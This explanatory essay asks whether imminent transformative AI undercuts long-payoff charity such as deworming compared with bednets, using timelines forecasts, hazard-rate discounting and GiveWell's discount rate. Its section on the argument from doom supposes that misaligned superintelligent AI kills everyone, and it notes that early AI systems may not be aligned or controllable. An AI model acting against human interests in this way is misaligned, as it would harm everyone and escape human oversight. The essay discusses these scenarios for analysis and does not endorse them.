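# Does Imminent Transformative AI Reduce the Value of Long-Term Investment in Other Causes?

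## The question and the background it needs

Some charitable projects produce benefits almost immediately, and others take decades. Many people who follow artificial intelligence closely now expect it to transform the economy within a few years. If they are right, a benefit due in thirty years will arrive in a world that nobody can predict with much confidence, which raises the question of whether it is still worth funding.

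Take two health programmes of equal cost. One hands out insecticide-treated bednets, which keep malaria mosquitoes off the people sleeping under them for about three years before the nets wear out. The other treats children for intestinal worms, and its main benefit, if the evidence for it holds up, is that the children earn more as adults. Now suppose a donor comes to believe that AI will transform the world in five years. The nets will have worn out by then, having prevented whatever malaria they were going to prevent. The treated children will mostly still be at school, and nearly everything the donor paid for lies on the far side of the change. (This counts only the illness that nets prevent. A child whom a net saves from death goes on living afterwards, and the value of those later years does depend on AI.)

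*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A person's *timelines* are the probabilities they assign to when it will arrive. The *payoff time* of an intervention is the delay between spending the money and getting the benefit, which is under three years for the nets and a decade or more for the worm treatment. The *discount rate* is the yearly percentage used to reduce the value of later benefits, and the *present value* of a stream of later benefits is what it is worth today after discounting. At a discount rate r, a benefit B that comes t years from now has a present value of B ÷ (1 + r)^t.

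Here is the donor's choice with invented numbers and a discount rate of 4%. Nets worth $100 a year to a family for three years have a present value of about $278. A treatment that raises a child's earnings by $20 a year for forty years, starting ten years from now, has the same present value, although the undiscounted totals are $300 and $800. The two would therefore tie in an ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis. If transformative AI arrives in exactly five years, the family will already have received the full benefit of the nets, but the child's extra earnings will not have started.

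Nobody knows that the date is five years off, though, and allowing for a range of possible dates reduces the expected loss. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have any effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, even if it is worth nothing when AI arrives first. The worm treatment loses more on the same timelines. Ord's median date is 2038, so the odds are roughly even that transformative AI arrives before a child treated in 2026 has earned adult wages for more than two or three years.

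### Undercutting and outweighing

The question here is whether AI *undercuts* other projects, meaning that it makes the projects themselves less valuable. This is different from AI *outweighing* a project, which happens when work on AI is worth more. If AI makes the treated children so rich as adults that an extra $20 a year is trivial to them, it undercuts the treatment, because the donor's money bought less than expected. This would be true even if there were no useful work to do on AI. If instead AI changes nothing for these children, but a dollar spent on making AI safe does ten times as much good as a dollar spent on treating worms, then AI outweighs the treatment. The treatment is as good as it ever was, but the donor has a better use for the money.

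The distinction matters to funders who can't move their money to AI work. A health ministry, or a foundation whose charter limits it to tropical disease, is choosing between deworming and bed nets, and undercutting can reverse the ranking of the two. A donor who is free to move the money and confident that AI work is always worth more should seemingly move it whether or not AI undercuts anything. But even that donor needs to know what deworming is worth, given AI's effects, to compare it with AI work.

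AI can also undercut a project only partly. A 2025 forum post, *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, asked whether the global health and animal welfare projects favoured by effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving by evidence, would still be worthwhile in a future that AI had transformed. One commenter estimated that a campaign to speed up the adoption of electrical stunning for farmed shrimp would be about half as cost-effective if the world were certain to end in ten years. The commenter still ranked the campaign orders of magnitude above AI safety work, on assumptions about shrimp suffering that many people would reject. On those assumptions, AI could undercut the campaign by half without outweighing it.

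Transformative AI can also make work on other causes more valuable. Controls on the ingredients for biological weapons do a modest amount of good while few people know how to make the weapons. If AI supplies that knowledge, getting the ingredients becomes the main remaining obstacle, so the controls do more good.

### A century in a decade

None of this would be pressing if AI were likely to change things slowly. A widely cited case for expecting the opposite comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, who think AI will probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in under ten. In outline:

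1. Research effort drives technology, and human research effort grows slowly, at about 4% a year.
2. AI research effort grows far faster. The cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together that is 25 times as much AI labour each year.
3. While AI does only a sliver of the world's research, this growth hardly shows. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined, total research effort starts growing at something like AI's rate.
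4. Extra effort has diminishing returns, because researchers duplicate one another's work and because the easy discoveries go first. The model for this is: growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4. S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The 0.75 stands for duplication and the 2.4 for the exhaustion of easy discoveries.
5. On that model, a century of progress at the pace of the last hundred years fits into a decade if research effort grows about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly doubles every year. The paper's conservative projection is fivefold growth a year, which makes ten-million-fold over the decade and would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress.

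The argument so far counts only the thinking that research requires, but research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and experiments that can't be rushed, such as drug trials in people. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average pace of progress doesn't depend on the slowest fields, that abundant thinking would be used to choose and analyse the best possible experiments, and that high returns would attract investment in equipment and robots. They allow for a further tenfold increase in the research effort required and still find a large margin.

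In a footnote, they try a more pessimistic model, in which extra researchers gradually run out of tasks that can be done in parallel, so progress rises only with the logarithm of their number. Ten million times the research effort then yields technological growth of about 20% a year, close to the target of 15%, which is ten times a normal rate of 1.5%. They concede that with so small a margin "the case no longer seems clear", but still judge a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. They expect drug development to speed up less than mathematics or computing, which matters for global health because better drugs and vaccines are among the things that would make today's programmes redundant. Their decade also starts only after AI has matched human researchers, possibly a few years after.

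### Forecasts at the end of 2026

So when might that be? Forecasters disagree, partly because they are forecasting different things.

- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, is at the short end. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that AI able to replace all of a leading company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.
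- Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. By AGI Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Earlier in 2026 the figure was three to five years.
- Ord's median of 2038, in the Forethought essay, is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were bad. The range that Ord considers 80% likely runs from three years to a hundred.
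- Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, a figure the same essay uses as its example of long timelines.

Ord and Erdil gave their dates before the evidence of autumn 2026, and both might now name earlier ones. The shortest timelines have certainly become shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, moved the median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August Kokotajlo gave even odds to the automated AI researcher arriving before 2029. By November the whole group thought 2027 likely. The main reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration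 due to AI itself. Forecasts that change this much in three months could change again, in either direction, since Kokotajlo's timelines had lengthened a little before they shortened.

Past forecasts provide some evidence about whose predictions of AI progress to trust. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

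Some of the misses were large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

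This is a good reason to distrust long timelines that rest on a general sense that AI is overhyped. It is a weaker reason to adopt the shortest timelines, because the fastest scenario also erred, by predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured progress at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and later revised that figure to about 75%.

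### From invention to ordinary life

Todd also notes that most people correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The forecasts that proved wrong were about what AI systems can do and how much money they bring in.

Arguments about timelines often conflate the date when an AI system exists with the date when it changes ordinary lives. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims: that AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that such systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Someone can accept the first two and doubt the third, since electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

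The most developed version of that doubt comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count even electricity as a "normal" technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, after another year and a half of rapid progress. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect the pace of transformation to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks the revolution could take a century and calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life", meaning things like family, food and transport.

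The precedents are only a partial guide to AI. Electricity could not redesign the factories that used it, but an AI system that does the work of engineers and managers might remove some of the obstacles that slowed earlier inventions. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts part of this. He argues that the normal-technology view holds unless there is a break such as AI rapidly improving itself, a possibility he thinks should be taken seriously. Even so, he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

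The value of a slow investment usually depends on the later date. The worm treatment pays off through higher wages, so the relevant date is when AI changes wages and living costs where the child lives, which could be long after a laboratory announces AGI. In the example above, if that change comes in five years, the child will not yet have received any of the treatment's $278 in higher earnings. If it comes in twenty years, the child will have received about $114, and if it comes in thirty, about $191.

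## Three arguments that AI makes other work pointless

What happens to the rest of that $278 depends on what AI does when it arrives. Some people in effective altruism expect AI to make nearly all other work pointless, whether it goes well or badly. In July 2025 Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at the research group Rethink Priorities distinguished three arguments for that view: AI will solve the problems that other people are working on, it will kill everyone, or it will change the world so much that donors should wait and see. The pair doubt that any of these arguments justifies abandoning whole causes.

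### AI will solve the problem

This argument assumes that AI is *aligned*, meaning that it does what people want it to do. It runs roughly like this:

1. People will soon build aligned superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human.
2. It will cure diseases, end poverty and replace factory farming faster and more cheaply than people could.
3. A project is worth only the difference it makes, compared with what would have happened anyway.
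4. So today's projects on those problems are worth almost nothing.

*AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* (Albert, 2025) made much the same case to other effective altruists. One reader replied that even if AI eradicates every disease in five years, a lot of children will die of malaria first. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, or about three million in five years, and nets and medicines could prevent some of those deaths. Step 4 therefore follows only for benefits that would come after the AI.

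For those later benefits, step 2 is most believable in medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI able to discover drugs could achieve far more than people do beforehand. But a drug still has to reach patients. Good HIV treatments have existed for years, but people lose access to them when a government stops paying for the clinics.

Factory farming is a harder case. Clatterbuck and a co-author first argued that even if AI invented a cheap way to grow meat from animal cells, companies would need years to build the plants to produce it. A commenter answered that AI could design much better processes and that investors could pay for many plants at once. Clatterbuck conceded this and relied instead on social and legal barriers, since people may not want the meat and the farm lobby may get it banned.

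*the future will be weirder than that*, a 2026 post written for animal advocates, argues that there is no plausible future in which AI is transformative and factory farming survives. In its view, either AI progress slows down, or AI replaces human judgement in every field, including lobbying and law, and today's politics stops mattering. It does seem odd to expect superintelligence to coexist with the 2026 farm lobby. But whatever replaces today's politics wouldn't necessarily be kinder to animals, because aligned AI does what people want and most people buy factory-farmed meat.

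In March 2026 the EA Forum held an *AGI & Animals Debate Week* on whether AGI that goes well for humans will go well for animals. Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, put the chance at about 30%, thinking mainly of wild animals. Someone who shares that estimate can't count on aligned AI to finish the animal movement's work. The argument that aligned AI will finish the work is much stronger for malaria, because nobody wants the disease to continue.

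### AI will kill everyone

The argument from doom starts from the opposite expectation, that superintelligent AI will probably be misaligned. On this view, misaligned AI will kill everyone, leaving no one to benefit from better schooling or a cooler climate. So the only projects worth funding are those that make this outcome less likely.

That would be right if extinction were certain. If it is uncertain, other projects keep their value in the cases where people survive. If p is the chance that AI kills everyone before a benefit arrives, the expected value of that benefit is (1 − p) times what it would otherwise have been. A 10% chance of extinction therefore removes 10% of the expected value of later benefits and none of the value that arrives earlier. The *retained value* of a project is the share of its planned later benefit that people still receive after transformative AI arrives, and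 in this case it averages 90%.

Estimates of p vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience at that event, held at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, but these people had chosen to attend. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

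Here is what each figure would do to the worm treatment, whose benefits start in ten years:

| Estimate | Chance | What remains of the $278 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5% | $264 |
| AI researchers in 2023, mean | 16.2% | $233 |
| Geoffrey Irving | about 50% | $139 |
| Marcus Williams, with no regulation or slowdown | 70% | $83 |

The first three rows probably overstate the loss, because they are calculated as if the whole risk fell within ten years, although neither the survey question nor Irving's statement specified a period. The survey also counted futures in which people lose power but stay alive, and some of those people might still earn wages. But the researchers answered in 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

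If dominating means removing most of a project's later value, p has to be above 50%. To remove nine-tenths of that value, which is closer to what "pointless" suggests, p would have to reach 90%.

A much smaller chance of extinction can still change which project is better. Suppose a slow project would be worth k times as much as a fast one if there were no risk of extinction. If the risk is p, the slow project is still better as long as k × (1 − p) is greater than 1, or p is less than 1 − 1/k. If the slow project starts out ten times as good, only a risk above 90% makes the fast one better. If it starts out twice as good, the threshold is 50%, and if it starts out 10% better, the threshold is about 9%. The nets and the worm treatment were equally good before accounting for the risk, so any risk favours the nets.

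Many people who find the doom case convincing are probably relying on a different argument, that preventing extinction does so much good that nothing else compares. This argument implies that AI work outweighs other work, but not that other work loses its value. Lowering the risk by one in a million would save more than 8,000 lives on average, counting only people alive today, whether the risk starts at 70% or 5%. The value of the work therefore depends on how far a given sum of money can lower the risk, rather than on how high the risk is to begin with.

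Clatterbuck and a co-author compare AI with nuclear war, which would also wipe out the benefits of most other projects, but hardly anyone concludes that all other work should stop until the danger of nuclear war has passed. They add that some disasters would leave people and animals alive in terrible conditions, such as permanent totalitarian rule, and that work to prevent those conditions becomes more valuable as the danger grows.

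### AI will change everything, so wait

Someone who expects AI to bring neither salvation nor extinction might still hold back from investing in other causes. AI will change costs, politics, technology and perhaps people's values in ways nobody can predict, so a plan made today will probably suit the later world badly. Money and skills should be useful in almost any world, so it is better to build them up now and act once things have settled.

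*the future will be weirder than that* illustrates this argument with an analogy from Daniel Kokotajlo, in which people in England experience the five centuries from 1520 to 2020 as five years. In the first year they read by candlelight and travel by horse. In the fourth they get railways, telephones and aircraft. A charity that wrote a five-year plan at the start would have got almost everything wrong.

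But the case for waiting depends on savings surviving the upheaval, and the same post's author doubts that they will, finding it implausible that AI will automate all labour while leaving shareholders' property rights intact. A donor who agrees has a reason to spend now, on projects that pay off quickly. In the comments, the author sees some merit in this and grants that AI may be so unpredictable that advocates should favour ordinary campaigns with near-term results.

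Waiting also damages a cause, because staff leave and expertise fades. After a ten-year shutdown, there may be nobody left who knows how to restart the work. Some knowledge will probably keep its value, such as whether chickens are sentient and what makes them suffer.

Clatterbuck and a co-author also argue that uncertainty alone doesn't lower a project's expected value. If AI has a 25% chance of doubling a project's value, a 25% chance of destroying it and a 50% chance of leaving it alone, the expected value is unchanged. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that doubling and destruction are equally likely. A detailed plan depends on many things staying as they are, so a random upheaval is more likely to break it than to improve it. For example, a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens helps only while there are supermarkets, eggs and cages. The odds look more even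 for something general, like public concern for animals.

### What the arguments share

All three arguments have a common structure, which Clatterbuck and the co-author set out in roughly these steps:

1. The value of the future passes through the AI transition, and work on other causes has no significant effect on the future except through it.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to make the transition go well.
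3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety research, makes the transition go well.
4. So direct work on AI is the only effective thing to do.

Some effective altruists already held the 2025 essay's premise by 2021. They assumed that present actions matter only through their effects before transformative AI arrives and their influence on how the transition goes. The upheaval would erase all other effects, or *wash them out*, leaving the world as it would have been anyway. One reason to believe this is that AI might allow *lock-in*, the fixing of values, laws or power for a very long time. If lock-in becomes possible soon after AI arrives, whatever holds at that moment persists, and earlier efforts have lasting effects only if they influenced it.

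The premise has a large effect on the case for preventing nuclear war. At a risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of a nuclear war before transformative AI is 22% if AI is fifty years away, but only 7% if it is fifteen years away. If nothing that happens after transformative AI arrives counts, the shorter timeline removes two-thirds of the danger that peace work could address. But if AI raised the yearly risk to 1.5%, the fifteen-year figure would be about 20%, and peace work could address nearly as much danger as on the fifty-year timeline.

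Others in the movement doubted the premise at the time. Countries, religions and political systems survived the industrial revolution. Campaigns for democracy and against slavery began before it and improved the world that came after, without needing to influence the revolution itself. These critics still thought the premise had perhaps an even chance of being roughly true, which would halve the expected value of effects that don't come from influencing the transition.

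The premise is also weaker if there is no single transition. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, other projects may have decades to take effect. Predictions that one technology will decide everything have failed before, including Bertrand Russell's 1951 forecast about nuclear weapons.

Other objections are to the claim that only direct AI work improves the transition. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, for example, that agreements on the use of space, made well in advance, could prevent a race to grab resources once AI makes space industry possible. Systems for detecting new pathogens would help in an AI-assisted biological attack. Changing people's attitudes to animals might change what they ask AI to do. If all of this counts as AI work, accepting the conclusion no longer requires anyone to leave their cause. Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025) make the related point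 in *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* that AI doesn't fit neatly into global health, animal welfare or existential risk, so comparisons between those categories can miss important considerations.

Even if other work would fail, it doesn't follow that AI work would succeed. One of Albert's readers saw no reason to think that an extra dollar or hour spent on AI would change anything, and Albert had no good answer for the average person beyond suggesting a career in AI policy. Some safety work may even have sped up AI development by drawing talent and money into the field.

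### Do the arguments undermine AI work too?

If aligned AI will solve everything, it may also solve the remaining problems with AI. If the future is too unpredictable for a plan to cut poverty, it may also be too unpredictable for a plan to regulate AI. Clatterbuck and a co-author conclude that donors should hold AI projects to the same standard as projects in other causes.

Albert welcomes part of this and wants AI systems to do alignment research because people are unlikely to manage it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns against relying on AI systems for this, since early ones may be unable to solve the problem quickly, or may not be aligned or controllable themselves.

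The objection seems to apply to some AI projects and not others. People could leave curing malaria to an aligned AI, though many would die in the meantime, but they can't leave the alignment of the first such system to a system that doesn't exist yet. Alignment research therefore has a deadline that malaria research lacks. The objection does apply to a detailed rule for the chatbots of 2026, which could be as obsolete in ten years as any anti-poverty plan.

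### Replies to the essay

In the most direct reply to the essay, a commenter argued that it had answered the wrong question, because AI matters so much that work on it outweighs nearly everything else, whether or not other projects keep their value. Clatterbuck agreed that undercutting wouldn't matter if AI always outweighed other projects and never undercut them, but doubted that this was generally true. This doesn't rule out the commenter's weaker claim that AI *almost* always outweighs them. The essay can't refute that claim because it doesn't estimate what AI work achieves per dollar.

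Another commenter thought the essay had picked a claim that was too easy to refute. In the commenter's view, AI might remove 50% to 90% of the value of other work, which would be enough to redirect large sums of money. As in the doom case, a project three times as good as the next option falls behind it only after losing more than two-thirds of its value, so a 50% loss would leave it ahead but a 90% loss would not.

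Clatterbuck accepted that AI could substantially reduce the value of many projects, but rejected even a milder general rule, because AI can also make a project more valuable. If AI is likely to make factory farming crueller through a particular technology, a campaign to ban that technology becomes more valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project's later benefits are worthless if AI kills everyone (10%) or solves the problem (50%), and unchanged otherwise (40%). Those benefits then retain 40% of their expected value. If 10 percentage points move from "unchanged" to a future in which AI makes the problem worse and the benefits three times as valuable, the retained value rises to 60%.

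The commenter who raised outweighing doubted that this happens often, and thought that a project that looks great when people ignore AI will seldom look much better when they take it into account. That is probably true of a project picked at random, but a funder can look for exceptions. Another commenter suggested looking in work on nuclear war and pandemics, which AI could make more likely, and maintaining spending there while cutting it for slow work against poverty, animal suffering and climate change.

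## Treating AI's arrival as a yearly risk in the discount rate

A funder advised to keep funding work on pandemics and trim slow work against poverty still needs to know how much to trim. To work that out, the funder has to include a full timeline of when transformative AI might arrive in the cost-effectiveness calculation, instead of one arrival date or one probability of extinction. The usual method treats AI's arrival the way an insurer treats a house fire, as an event that could happen in any year. The *hazard rate* is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet.

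### From a timeline to a present value

Suppose the hazard is the same every year, and call it h. The chance that AI has still not arrived after n years is (1 − h)^n. Someone whose median is n years thinks that this chance is one half, so (1 − h)^n = ½, which gives

h = 1 − 2^(−1/n)

A median arrival time of five years means a hazard of 12.9% a year, ten years means 6.7%, and twenty years means 3.4%. For a forecast with probability p of arrival within n years, the yearly hazard is h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n), so Ord's one in five within five years is about 4.4% a year.

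The present value of a project is then

sum over all years t of: B_t ÷ (1 + r)^t × [S_t + (1 − S_t) × v]

B_t is the benefit planned for year t, r is the ordinary discount rate (the one a funder would use if AI were not an issue), and S_t is the chance that AI has not arrived by year t. People get the whole benefit if AI has not arrived, and a fraction v of it, the retained value, if it has.

At an ordinary discount rate of 2.6%, $100 due in thirty years is worth $46.30 today. If AI has the same chance of arriving each year and its median arrival time is ten years away, the chance that it has not arrived within thirty years is one in eight. If its arrival makes the money worthless (v = 0), the present value falls to an eighth of $46.30, or $5.79. If its arrival leaves half the value intact (v = 0.5), the expected share of value remaining is 1/8 + 7/8 × 0.5 = 0.5625, and the present value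 is $26.04.

When v is zero, adding the hazard to the discount rate gives the same result. The 2.6% discount rate and the 6.7% hazard combine to about 10% a year, and $100 discounted at that rate for thirty years is again worth $5.79. This shortcut fails when v is above zero. At v = 0.5, AI can never remove more than half of a benefit, however late the benefit comes, whereas an extra 6.7% a year eventually removes nearly all of it.

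A project that pays $100 a year in years 16 to 55, as treating a small child might through higher adult earnings, has a present value of about $1,680 without AI. With a median of ten years until AI arrives, that falls to $236 if v = 0 and $958 if v = 0.5. A project that pays $100 a year in years 1 to 3 is worth $285 without AI, and with the same ten-year median it is worth $249 if v = 0 and $267 if v = 0.5. The table shows the share of the no-AI value that remains for this median and two others.

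| Median | Hazard | Years 1–3, v = 0 | Years 1–3, v = 0.5 | Years 16–55, v = 0 | Years 16–55, v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12.9% | 76% | 88% | 3% | 51% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 87% | 94% | 14% | 57% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 93% | 97% | 35% | 68% |

For the slow project, v matters as much as the date of AI's arrival. Doubling the median from ten years to twenty raises the share of value that remains from 14% to 35%, and so does keeping the ten-year median and raising v from 0 to 0.25. Shorter timelines make v more important, because more of the benefits then come after AI arrives. With a five-year median and v = 0.5, 51% of the value remains, nearly all of it from benefits that come after AI's arrival.

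This is awkward, because people have put far more work into forecasting dates than into estimating v. In the invented example at the end of the last section, a small shift in the probabilities raised v from 40% to 60%. That change adds about 17 percentage points for the slow project on a ten-year median, and less than three for the fast one.

### Why a constant hazard misleads

A constant yearly hazard of 6.7% implies that someone still waiting for transformative AI in 2066 would think it just as likely to arrive in the next year as people did in 2026. But after forty years of waiting, almost everyone would have concluded that building it was harder than it had looked, and lowered their estimate.

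Suppose instead that a donor is unsure of the hazard. There is a 50% chance that AI is close, with a hazard of 21% a year, and otherwise some obstacle slows it, with a hazard of 1% a year. The median arrival time is still ten years, but the rest of the distribution is quite different.

| Years from now | No AI yet, constant hazard | No AI yet, uncertain hazard | Hazard in the following year, uncertain case |
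|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 25% | 41% | 1.2% |
| 40 | 6% | 33% | 1.0% |

The hazard falls because the donor learns from waiting. If AI is close, it will probably arrive within ten years, so if it hasn't by then, the slow case is probably true. With v = 0, the project that pays off in years 16 to 55 now keeps 37% of its value instead of 14%. The project that pays off in years 1 to 3 keeps slightly less than before, 81% instead of 87%, because more of the risk falls early.

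This is an instance of a result published in 1998 by the economist Martin Weitzman. Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, present it for a population whose members each discount the future at a different constant rate. Averaging their discount factors gives

P(t) = p₁e^(−r₁t) + p₂e^(−r₂t) + …

where p₁ is the share of people who use the rate r₁, and so on. As t grows, the terms with high rates shrink to almost nothing and the term with the lowest rate makes up nearly the whole sum. The effective rate therefore falls over time towards the lowest rate that anyone holds. Weitzman concluded that people should discount the far future at the lowest possible rate. The mathematics is the same if the rates are hazards and the shares are one person's probabilities for them.

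Brody and Hughston also consider rates that follow an exponential distribution with mean L, which makes the average discount factor after t years 1 ÷ (1 + Lt). With a mean hazard of 10% a year, the chance of no AI is 50% after ten years and 17% after fifty. A constant hazard with the same ten-year median would leave only a 3% chance after fifty.

In the two-speed example, the slow world supplies over 99% of what remains of the slow project's value. It follows that the arguments about whether AI will arrive in 2027 or 2029 hardly matter to a project like this. If the hazard in the fast world were 50% instead of 21%, the project would lose less than half a percentage point. If the chance of the slow world were 25% instead of 50%, the project would lose half of what it had left. The evidence from autumn 2026 therefore counts against slow projects mainly to the extent that it makes very long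 timelines less believable. (All this is for v = 0. At v = 0.5 the fast world contributes too, and the slow world's share of the value drops to about 63%.)

In real forecasts, the hazard may rise before it falls. If Ord puts 10% of his probability below three years and 10% above a hundred, the forecasts in that essay imply a hazard of about 3.5% a year for the first three years, 5.7% for the next two, 6.5% from then until 2038, and an average of 1.8% after that. On those figures, the slow project keeps about 35% of its value with v = 0, compared with 19% under a constant hazard with the same median. The 35% is probably a little high, since the hazard after 2038 is more likely to decline gradually than drop at once, but a funder who uses only Ord's median would still badly undervalue the project.

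### Extinction risk in the Stern Review

Economists included hazards in discount rates long before anyone proposed doing so for AI. In a tradition that Brody and Hughston trace to Frank Ramsey in 1928, economists argue that a benefit shouldn't count for less merely because it comes later, and that the only justification for a pure time discount is the chance that some calamity will stop the benefit from arriving. Nicholas Stern followed this tradition in the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, and used a rate of 0.1% a year to represent the chance of human extinction. That rate implies about a 9.5% chance of extinction over a century.

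Other estimates of extinction risk give similar annual rates. A researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, calculated in a forum reply that Ord's estimate of a one in six risk over a century comes to 0.18% a year. The organisation discounted future donations at 3.5%, following British Treasury guidance, so the extinction risk was small by comparison.

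Adding the hazard to the discount rate gives the right answer for extinction because v, the share of a benefit that survives the event, is zero. Transformative AI might leave most of a benefit intact. If its median arrival time is ten years, its yearly hazard is also 67 times the 0.1% Stern uses for extinction, so a mistake about v that would hardly matter at Stern's rate can change a project's value several times over.

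### GiveWell's 1.4%

GiveWell, which recommends charities on the basis of detailed cost-effectiveness estimates, discounts future income at 4% a year. The rate had three parts when Kudymowa and Hu, in *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, examined it at GiveWell's request in 2023. The largest, 1.7 points, was there because people will be richer later and an extra dollar will then matter less to them. Another 0.9 points covered benefits such as better nutrition that build on themselves if they come early. The remaining 1.4 points were for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that a catastrophe, political instability or a major change in the structure of the economy prevents the benefit. (The 2.6% in the examples above is GiveWell's 4% without these 1.4 points.)

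Transformative AI is one of the clearest examples of a major change in economic structure. But a hazard of 1.4% a year implies a median wait of about fifty years. That would be a long timeline even if the 1.4% covered only AI, and it also has to cover wars, pandemics and political collapse.

The figure came from the judgement of James Snowden, then a researcher at GiveWell. Kudymowa and Hu advised keeping it because it was roughly in line with the 0.1% to 2.3% that other organisations used, though they had low confidence in this advice and had spent little time on it. The comparison is weak support because, as they point out, most of the other organisations measured only the risk of death or extinction, and GiveWell's definition is much broader. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), for example, used 0.225% a year for extinction risk over periods longer than 25 years.

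The highest of those estimates came from a review by the charity analysts SoGive. Joshi, its main author, put catastrophic risks at 2.3% a year and subtracted 0.1 points because uncertainty about the rate should make it decline over time. The overall discount rate came to 4.8%, which lowered the estimated value of deworming by about 15%. The 0.1-point deduction is a very small allowance for Weitzman's effect, though SoGive was considering a far lower annual risk than current AI timelines imply.

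Oscar Delaney made the case about AI directly, writing as OscarD (2022), in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, an entry in a GiveWell contest for criticism. (TAI is transformative AI.) Delaney accepted that GiveWell had no reason to become expert in AI forecasting, but thought that it should then use the timelines of people who were, or explain why it disagreed. The post took two forecasts from that year:

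- Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Over eighteen years that is a hazard of 3.8%. It exceeds GiveWell's 1.4% by 2.4 points, which Delaney rounded up to 3 to leave room for other disasters, making a discount rate of 7%.
- A survey of 738 experts had a median of 2059, for a hazard of 1.9%. Delaney took this to suggest a rate of about 5%.

At a 7% discount rate, the estimated cost-effectiveness of the deworming charities fell by 45% to 46%, and at 5% it fell by 19%. Those are about the losses one would expect if treatment raises earnings for forty years, starting eight or nine years after treatment.

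Both forecasts now look slow. With the same pattern of earnings, a ten-year median implies a discount rate of about 10%, and deworming would lose about two-thirds of the value it has at GiveWell's 4%. These figures assume v = 0, as Delaney's method does. If v is 0.5 and AI's arrival replaces the 1.4 points entirely, the loss is only about 15%. Someone who accepts a ten-year median could therefore think GiveWell's rate is badly wrong or nearly right, depending on v.

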